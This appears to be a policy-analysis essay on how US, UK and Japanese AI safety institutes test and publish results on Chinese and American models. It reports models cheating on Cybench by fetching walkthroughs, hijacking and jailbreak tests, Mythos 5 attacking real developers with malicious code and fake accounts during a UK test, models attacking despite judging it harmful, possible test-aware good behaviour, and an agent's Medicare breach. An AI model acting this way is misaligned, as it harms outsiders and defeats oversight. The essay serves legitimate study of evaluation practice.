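The result of CAISI's cost comparison depends on which American model it chooses. NIST's headline finding in 2025 was that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the figure behind it came from a comparison with only one. For V4, CAISI published its selection rule, which excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. This is a hard test for DeepSeek because it excludes the expensive American models that V4 would easily have undercut.

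Hartford mistakenly described CAISI's 2025 finding as a claim about the price per token. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them to finish a job. CAISI's later report compares the full cost of tasks that both GPT-5.4 mini and V4 solved. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million tokens of new input and $4.50 per million of output, while V4 cost $1.74 and $3.48, so neither was clearly cheaper by list price. V4 cost about a fifth as much for input it had already processed, which matters for an agent that rereads the same files at every step.

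### The model and the service

CAISI evaluated V4 by running the model on cloud-based processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, rather than testing the service that most casual users of DeepSeek know. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI described the same approach to Chinese open-weight models and acknowledged that tests of a live service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

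A developer's service can put extra filters around a model, as American services do with their closed models, while a downloaded copy has none unless the user adds them. Comparing a downloaded copy of DeepSeek with an American closed model gives a fair picture to a company that plans to run DeepSeek's weights without adding filters, but it may exaggerate how readily DeepSeek's own app would help a criminal.

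Hartford instead complained that NIST had blurred three situations: using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights locally, which sends nothing; and using a copy hosted by another company. He was right that download counts don't measure how much data reaches China. But his advice to run the model and check that no data leaves the machine addresses spying, while CAISI's main security finding was about hijacking. A malicious email can mislead an agent even if the model never sends data to China.

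Running the weights can also introduce mistakes, because a badly configured model scores too low. CAISI checked for this by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That rules out gross errors but is weaker evidence about long tasks with tools, where V4 did worst. CAISI used the same basic agent software and budget rules for every model, which treats them equally but may not produce each model's best score. It noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for similar reasons.

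According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI drafted guidance on benchmark testing in early 2026 that emphasised transparency, validity and reproducibility. Downloaded weights make results easier to reproduce, since anyone can repeat the public tests on the same model. Private questions make a score more valid but somewhat less transparent and reproducible.

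### American flaws, reported elsewhere

CAISI had found American models cheating on Cybench, one of its tests. GPT-5 looked up the answer or a walkthrough online in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. None of the DeepSeek models CAISI checked did. Three cases can't explain much of GPT-5's lead over V3.1 on Cybench, 73.5% to 40%, but they concern the reliability of an American score. NIST reported the cheating on a separate page, and the DeepSeek summary doesn't mention it.

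American models can be hijacked too. CAISI, UK AISI and several developers analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 advanced models. According to NIST, at least one attack succeeded against each model. In an earlier hijacking exercise, which NIST described at the time, CAISI tested an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI therefore did publish weaknesses in American models, but it presented them as lessons in how to test AI, while it presented DeepSeek's as risks of using DeepSeek.

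Hartford asked why nobody had tested American models for American bias. The reason is that the Action Plan covered only Chinese talking points. A test made of Communist Party narratives will naturally find more of them in Chinese models. That doesn't make the finding false, but a reader in Brazil or Indonesia can't use the score to judge which country's models give the more balanced account of world politics.

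### Cost and popularity in a security report

Hartford called the report industrial policy, citing the Action Plan behind it and Lutnick's statement. He objected to calling it security research, but saw nothing inherently wrong with a government promoting its own industry. The Action Plan partly supports his claim, since it calls for the world to adopt American AI and asks CAISI to track the competition.

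The findings on cost and adoption could look like further support for Hartford's charge. Adoption reasonably belongs in a security report, because a flaw matters more when more people use the product. The case for including price is weaker, because price helps a buyer decide but a low price doesn't make a model safer. NIST's 2025 summary nevertheless listed cost alongside security among DeepSeek's shortcomings. The V4 report makes this practice look better in hindsight, since CAISI kept measuring cost even when the result favoured DeepSeek. If it had stopped in 2026, Hartford's charge would be much harder to answer.

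CAISI did not publish a separate report on every Chinese model it tested, even though it had an order to publish and the models came from a rival country. The Alibaba model Qwen3-Next-80B appears in the chart of censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, and another Alibaba model, QwQ, appears in the check for cheating on Cybench, but neither has its own report. CAISI may have thought them too minor for one.

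## Joint and allied testing of Chinese models, June to November 2026

CAISI's next report was on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The text was edited between those dates, because the copy dated 8 July gives Z.ai's stock-market value "as of July 17". Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, a newer Chinese rival to GLM-5.2, on 16 July, the day before the report was published.

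### Good and bad news about GLM-5.2

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI disagreed, mainly because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on its private programming test, PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The two models were nearly level in mathematics. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with an instruction that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, so a tester who wanted a low score could have left it out.

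The safeguard results were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) and did not mention a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI called these results a lower bound on the danger, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals.

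GLM-5.2's best result was on resistance to hijacking. CAISI hid 31 published attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read, and none of them worked. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Less than a year earlier, one of CAISI's most damaging findings about DeepSeek had been how easily it could be hijacked. CAISI listed the new result among the key findings on its summary page, though an office that wanted only to discredit Chinese AI would have had good reason to leave it out. This is evidence against the prediction that governments are slow to publish good news about a rival's model.

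### A quieter report than the one on DeepSeek

NIST had announced the 2025 DeepSeek results under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". The announcement included Howard Lutnick's statement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) reproduced. NIST also announced the results of the test of Communist Party narratives.

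The GLM-5.2 report has plain headings for overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards. It has no quotation from a minister, no test of political narratives and no price comparison. CAISI qualified many of its judgements with "probably" or "appears", including the ones that favoured Z.ai.

Several explanations fit this change. Officials may have wanted to avoid provoking Beijing between Trump's visit there in May and Xi's visit to Washington in September. CAISI may have decided that hacking was more urgent than censorship, because in April two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured. Staff may have preferred a drier document that engineers would trust. CAISI may also have run the narrative test and found little worth reporting.

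CAISI published censorship results in December 2025 but had already left them out of its report of 1 May 2026. By then the jump in hacking ability had happened and the Beijing summit was two weeks away, so either could explain the change. Lutnick's absence from the GLM-5.2 report is weak evidence of diplomatic caution. He reportedly used the results on Kimi K3 a week later to declare American dominance in AI, so nobody seems to have told him to stop talking about Chinese models.

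### Britain compares open models with closed ones

At about the same time, UK AISI published Britain's first public comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The report was out by 20 July, when the newsletter Import AI (2026) discussed it. It covers the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but never mentions China. UK AISI sorted models by whether the public could download them, and said it chose these two because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

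The testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what would suit a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, so UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months. It treated the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

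Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when asked again. The Chinese models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

UK AISI devoted a paragraph to the benefits of open weights, such as private hosting and research that closed models don't allow, before describing the risks. Its advice was for network defenders, who now had less time to prepare before similar skills became available without the same safeguards. A Chinese diplomat would have trouble calling this an attack on Chinese industry. The institute may have chosen its categories for that reason, but they are also the natural ones for the question it asked, since the danger it described comes from the release of the weights and would be the same whatever the developer's nationality.

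Britain did not publish the similar measurements it made in 2025, when open models were further behind. Its first public comparison therefore came when the results were more worrying. That timing is consistent with an institute that wants to warn defenders, but not with one that is mainly trying to avoid annoying Beijing.

### How two governments tested Kimi K3

UK AISI wrote in that comparison that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once Moonshot released the weights. Instead, it and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, four days before the planned release.

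UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before anyone could download it, and they did not explain how they got access. They said only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, sells access to it through its own service. The simplest explanation is that the testers used a customer account. Each question would then have passed through Moonshot's computers, which would also explain the short list of tests, since CAISI had avoided Z.ai's and DeepSeek's services when it tested their models. But the institutes used some private tests as well as public ones, and they probably would not have wanted to send the private ones to a Chinese company. Another firm may have hosted the model, or Moonshot may have made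 a special arrangement with the institutes.

The distinction matters for judging how much testing a government can do without a developer's help. If the two institutes were ordinary customers, they needed nobody's permission, but Moonshot could have closed their account. Cooperation from Moonshot would be more surprising than any of the test results, because it would mean a Chinese company let two Western governments test its model before it released the weights.

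Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the best American models. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already finished it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. ExploitBench is a public set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

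Joint publication helps both governments. For the United States, a British signature makes the report harder to dismiss as industrial policy, because British companies aren't being compared with Moonshot. Britain shares the political risk with a partner that Beijing already regards as a rival, and it strengthens a relationship on which its access to American models partly depends.

Britain also gave up some control over how the results were presented and used. The joint charts divide models into American and Chinese ones, as CAISI's do, although UK AISI had just published a comparison that did not group models by nationality. Once the report was public, Britain had no say over how Lutnick used it.

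### GLM-5.3 and the visit to Washington

Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a warning about the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai also published its own ExploitBench score and had the model evaluated by vetted security partners before releasing the weights.

CAISI's assessment of 17 September confirmed the hacking ability that Z.ai had already advertised. CAISI scored the model at about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7, so the American government credited the Chinese model with more ability than its maker did. The method may explain the whole difference, because CAISI tried each task three times and kept the best result, which raises the score.

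In November the House Homeland Security Committee cited CAISI's ranking to argue for restricting Chinese AI, saying that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. The ranking compared GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so it doesn't show how far the model trails closed ones. For that comparison, the committee relied on a statement by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

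### Japan finds a mistake in its own test

Japan's AI Safety Institute published a note on 2 October comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute concluded that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. This was reassuring news about a Chinese model but already out of date, because CAISI had published on the stronger GLM-5.3 two weeks earlier. The institute then tested GLM-5.3 too, because others had reported that it was better at attacks.

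The first run gave an implausibly low score. According to 日本時事新聞, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with the 2.80 that the institute had recorded for the model's predecessor. The staff checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the grading tool, which runs an exploit and determines what it can do. A model gets no credit for a working exploit that it doesn't submit.

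The testers changed three settings at once, all concerning how the test software handled the model's reasoning. One change made the software send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's average rose slightly under the new settings, to 3.37. The institute couldn't say which change had mattered most.

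The scores from all the testers can be put on one scale as percentages of the maximum.

| ExploitBench score | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 July | 21% | Not tested | 38% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 24% | Not tested | Not given |
| Z.ai's own figure | Not given | 54% | Not given |
| CAISI, 17 September | Not given | 61%, best of three attempts | Not given |
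| Japan, original settings | 18% | 4% | 33% |
| Japan, corrected settings | 21% | 52% | Not retested |

Apart from Japan's failed run, the figures for each model are fairly close, although four organisations produced them. For GLM-5.3, the developer's score lies between those of the two governments. Any distortion by either government to suit its foreign policy would have had to be small. The failed run is a better warning about what can go wrong. If the institute had published it without reading the logs, a government would have told Japanese companies, by mistake and without any political motive, that the most dangerous downloadable model was harmless.

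The institute found that GLM-5.3 reached the top level of difficulty on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. So a government allied with the United States published a table in which a Chinese model beat an American one at hacking. However, GLM-5.3 looked better because the institute compared it with Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos Preview, which had scored 57% in CAISI's July tests.

The wording was as cautious as Britain's. The note's title refers to open-weight models and lessons for fixing software flaws, while the newspaper's headline calls GLM-5.3 "Chinese-made". The institute said that it had tested the browser component without the protections that surround it in a real browser, and that the model might have seen solutions during training because the flaws were already known. It also warned that a skill that doesn't appear in one test may appear when an attacker gives the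 model better tools. Much of the report is about how a company could use such results to decide which flaws to fix first, though the institute admitted that it hadn't tested whether this would improve decisions.

Japan relies on the United States for its defence and sells a great deal to China, so the theory of political costs predicts that it would avoid publishing alone. Its institute published alone anyway, apparently without any legal duty to, which counts against the prediction. The political cost was probably low by then, because Z.ai, CAISI and Anthropic had already described GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The security firm Irregular had published its own results the day before, calling them the best it had recorded from an openly available model, as AsiaOne reported. Japan's report doesn't show what the institute would do if it were the first to find something, or if it found a backdoor.

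### Do the reports avoid summits?

The table lists the reports on Chinese models and three meetings between Trump and Xi in date order. The last column shows the number of days from a model's launch to the report.

| Date | Report or meeting | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI on three DeepSeek models | Varies by model |
| Late October 2025 | **Trump and Xi meet in South Korea** | |
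| 12 December 2025 | CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 at most |
| Mid-May 2026 | **Trump and Xi meet in Beijing** | |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 31 |
| By 20 July 2026 | UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 at most for GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 7 |
| 17 September 2026 | CAISI on GLM-5.3 | 34 |
| 23 September 2026 | **Xi arrives near Washington** | |
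| 2 October 2026 | Japan's institute on GLM-5.2 | 108 |
| 30 October 2026 | Japan's institute on GLM-5.3 | 77 |

CAISI kept publishing before summits. It took part in six of these reports, and two of them came out in the two weeks before a summit. If the six dates had fallen at random over the year, the expected number would have been about 0.7, and the chance of two or more would have been roughly 15%. That chance is too high for the timing to support the opposite theory, that Washington releases bad news before talks to gain leverage. The two-week window is also arbitrary, and only one report would fall within a ten-day window.

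Model launches explain the publication dates better than Xi's visit does. CAISI has no published timetable, but it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between 31 and 36 days after each was launched. On that pattern, the GLM-5.3 report was due in mid-September whether or not Xi was coming.

However, CAISI normally tests Chinese models by downloading them, and Z.ai released these weights two weeks after the announcement, so CAISI took only about 20 days from their release. Somebody may have hurried the report out before the visit. CAISI may also have needed less time because it assessed only hacking, whereas the GLM-5.2 report had also covered general ability, safeguards and hijacking. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also addressed the subject in September, in a joint advisory that the House committee later drew on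 in its investigation of Chinese models.

If the Commerce Department had shelved an assessment in early May to protect the Beijing meeting, this table would not show it. CAISI tests more models than it reports on separately. For example, the GLM-5.2 report includes safeguard tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was not the subject of any of the three US assessments of Chinese models that CNAS had counted by June. The lack of a separate report may have an ordinary explanation, such as a staff shortage, but the dates don't show the reason.

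The meetings are also all American. Britain and Japan have their own diplomatic calendars with China, and a test of their behaviour would need those dates. Japan's long delays seem to have technical causes, because its institute started late on GLM-5.2 and had to repeat its test of GLM-5.3.

### Governments with a reason to publish

South Korea had a more urgent reason than most to test a Chinese model. In late September and early October, attackers breached several of its largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which relied on public reports, the attackers used an open-source tool developed in China for testing how easily a network can be broken into. A DeepSeek model powered the tool.

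Korean banks could learn from a government test how much of the attack the model could have carried out by itself. The test could not identify the attacker, since anyone can download both the tool and the model. It also would not establish that DeepSeek had done anything wrong, just as the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench do not show that Google had. South Korean officials might still hesitate, because a technical report on a Chinese model would be easy to read as an accusation soon after an attack on the country's banks.

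South Korea has shown that it can speak publicly about a Chinese model without partners, as its intelligence service did in February 2025. Its AI institute also belongs to the Network, along with those of Singapore, Australia, Canada, France and the EU. The Network's joint exercises offer little guidance on testing Chinese models jointly, since the only models named in them by mid-2025 were American or French.

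The reports from Washington, London and Tokyo leave open whether these other governments published anything about Chinese models in the second half of 2026. A cyber-security agency, rather than an AI institute, may have issued a warning, or a ministry may have published a test only in its own language. A government that published nothing may simply have had nobody to do the work. Australia, for example, was still setting up its institute in May.

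Computing costs are a poor excuse for not running a test like Japan's. 日本時事新聞 reports that running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and would have cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. It is harder to find staff who would read the logs after seeing a score of 0.61.

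## Findings about an ally's models, 2025 to 2026

UK AISI's staff had their own reason to reread logs in July 2026, after Claude Mythos 5, an American model made by Anthropic, targeted real people during a hacking test. UK AISI published the finding within a week. The theory of political costs predicts that Britain would handle such a finding quietly, because it needs American companies' consent to test their closed models properly and relies on the United States for defence and intelligence.

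### The July incident

The test compared two simulated networks. UK AISI ran seven models on them 122 times. The developers' hacking filters were off, and the models had internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July, staff found the problem after a security alert and stopped every run within about an hour.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included out-of-scope actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in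 five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI also admitted its own mistakes. Errors in its instructions for some runs made the task look impossible unless the model went out of bounds. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it was not monitoring the runs live. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, described the episode as the British government accidentally attacking other companies. The institute has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

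Before publishing, UK AISI told GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the model had left there and warn the users the model had contacted. The institute also contacted others who were affected and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation.

The incident would have been difficult to keep secret, because the malicious code had been on a public website and a member of the public had already become suspicious of it. American companies had also already made similar admissions. OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, and Forkast reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests run with the security firm Irregular. Publication in August is therefore only modest evidence of British candour.

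The companies' announcements had "rattled policymakers", according to The Record. On 6 August Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, used UK AISI's findings to argue for controls on American companies. He said the findings made it much more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill he sponsors with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. No complaint from the Trump administration to London has become public.

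### The October study

After the incident report, UK AISI chose to investigate whether other models would do the same, and published the results on 23 October.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, began by replaying the incident. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether going ahead would do harm.

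After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Of the six other models in this part of the study, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

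For the second part, the researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has a legitimate hacking task and could attack an outsider to complete it. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
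| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but when it stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further if an attack were easier.

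The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are the most politically interesting result, because Anthropic would naturally like to credit them to better training. Järviniemi and colleagues would not confirm that explanation. Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its behaviour was being tested (2% of runs), while the newer models suspected it much more often, and a model that recognises such a test may behave well only for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. The institute's data also allowed the explanation that favoured Anthropic, so an institute anxious to please the company could easily have accepted it.

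Anthropic published its analysis on the same day and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI (2026) mentioned Anthropic's analysis in its own summary. Both organisations therefore presented the finding as a shared problem, which probably made the finding less awkward for both governments. UK AISI also gave the records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for independent review.

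### The hardened network

On 1 December UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the institute's small, weakly defended network, and its builders did not plant a way in. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the small network, in April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model was the second.

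*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC, Britain's cyber-security agency, reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
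| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The test conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have.

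This report was less awkward for OpenAI than it looks, because UK AISI wrote that its results supported the company's own rating of the model. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability at launch, after saying in August, before the model's release, that it could not rule out that level. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

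OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for testing from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. The British results came out about two weeks after the release, a delay similar to those in the joint tests of 2024. The NCSC responded by telling British organisations to reassess their defences.

### What access depends on

UK AISI can switch off a model's filters because developers treat it as a trusted partner under their voluntary agreements. For the October study, Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete incident records, while a larger group would see redacted copies. The two teams discussed their findings as they worked. Such discussion catches mistakes, but it also lets a developer argue for softer wording, and readers of the finished report can't see what changed between drafts.

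If a developer ended its agreement, UK AISI would lose access to the models' full reasoning and the option to switch off the filters, neither of which ordinary customers get. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that reading the full reasoning had been crucial to understanding the incident. The institute might not be able to use Mythos 5 even as a customer, because Anthropic offers the model by invitation only.

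By October UK AISI had also tested Mythos 5.1 after its release, with the filters off and the full reasoning visible. Anthropic had refused to give the institute access before release, so the institute lost its chance to warn people early. Calling the refusal a punishment for the incident report would be a guess.

Developers also have reasons to keep the arrangement going, which gives UK AISI some room to be critical. A government institute's confirmation makes a company's own safety claims more believable, and a company that cut off its tester after a bad report would look as if it had more to hide.

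### The American restriction of June 2026

A developer's consent does not help if the US government overrides it. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for general customers. The suspension lasted more than two weeks (The News International, 2026, *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access to both models began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

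It is unclear whether the order stopped foreign institutes from testing the models, because they use them under separate agreements rather than as members of the public. If UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5, it had regained it by 25 July, when the behaviour described in the incident report began. The restriction is no longer in force, but the Commerce Department could impose another.

American sanctions had exposed the same weakness at the Huawei centre. Nobody has suggested that Washington imposed the June order to punish a foreign institute for a finding. Still, the order would have freshly reminded any British official nervous about offending Washington of what it could do. UK AISI published its incident report five weeks after the restriction ended, which suggests that any such nervousness did not prevent publication.

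### The Medicare breach

Australia's case began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", the magazine Information Age reported in November.

A prime minister who publicly criticises an American company takes a bigger diplomatic risk than an institute that releases a technical report. But this prime minister was responding to harm that had already happened, on a system that holds Australians' health data. Silence could have looked like indifference to his own voters, so it was probably riskier politically than speaking. He also directed his criticism at OpenAI rather than the United States.

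The delay of about three months shows how much a government depends on others for such news. This one had no finding until September, so until then it had no decision to make about publishing. The Medicare breach is therefore evidence that an ally will complain when its citizens are affected, but it is little evidence of how an ally handles its own test results.

### Fines and visa bans

Unlike Britain's institute, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce rules for AI models since August 2026. The rules come from the EU's AI Act and cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and if these don't settle whether the developer is complying, it can require access to the model and test it. It can also investigate the most powerful models for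 risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

American anger at the EU has mostly concerned other laws. In August 2025, President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" and limits on chip exports for countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. The next month, the press reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held up an antitrust fine on Google because of the trade dispute with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

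On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission cited misleading blue check marks, a poor public record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on "the American people". Later that month, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI company Mistral.

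On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans' opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four ran organisations that campaign against online hatred and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published a test of ChatGPT that August. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and judged about half of 1,200 answers harmful. The State Department didn't cite that test, but people who publish findings about American products could reasonably see the visa bans as a warning.

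The Commission still opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, after users had made it produce sexualised images of real people. The Commission was examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its service in Europe. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened its own investigation of X two weeks earlier.

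The X fine and the Grok investigation show what the United States has punished, though neither is an unfavourable test result. The fine did not depend on any test of an AI model, and the investigation concerns a platform's legal duties. Washington threatened tariffs over laws and fines, while UK AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and the GPT-6 models carried no penalty and drew no known threat. Similarly, Reagan could admit that Pakistan had broken American rules once he was free to waive the penalty.

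The difference could make it harder for the EU than for Britain to be frank about an American model. A bad result from UK AISI does some damage to the developer's reputation, but the developer's lawyers and the White House will read one from the Commission as the first step towards a fine. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing test results on a fixed schedule, separately from its decisions about penalties, but the same body would still be publishing the results and imposing the penalties.

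### Are allies spared?

The British reports contradict the simplest version of the claim that governments spare their allies criticism. UK AISI named the models and described deception by one of them, even though the theory predicts that such findings about behaviour are the hardest to publish about an ally.

UK AISI's severe findings about American models came from tests that the developers had made possible. The institute discussed the October findings with Anthropic before publishing them, and the December report agreed with OpenAI's own rating. These cases therefore don't show what UK AISI would do with a damaging finding that a developer disputed and wanted to keep quiet, although none of this makes the results wrong.

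Access may also distort the record for reasons largely unrelated to alliances. All eight models in the October study came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the December report covered only OpenAI's, although UK AISI expects to test other companies' models later. The developers who cooperate most with the institute are therefore the most likely to have their models' faults published, while a company that refuses access avoids the embarrassment. Treating the number of critical reports as a measure of danger would penalise the companies that allowed the most scrutiny.

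A dated list of every model UK AISI has tested, including those in the unpublished tests of 2024, would be the most useful evidence for judging whether it publishes candidly or selectively. If the list showed that it had published mild and severe findings about American models at similar rates, the suspicion of selection would be much weaker. If the missing reports were mostly severe, the reports on Mythos 5 would look like exceptions that circumstances had forced it to publish.

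METR's review may also help, since its staff can compare the published account of the July incident with the records. They can't tell whether UK AISI withheld other tests without seeing those tests as well. Earlier drafts would show whether developers had persuaded the institute to soften its conclusions. If UK AISI published a severe finding over a developer's objection and then kept its access, that would also be informative.

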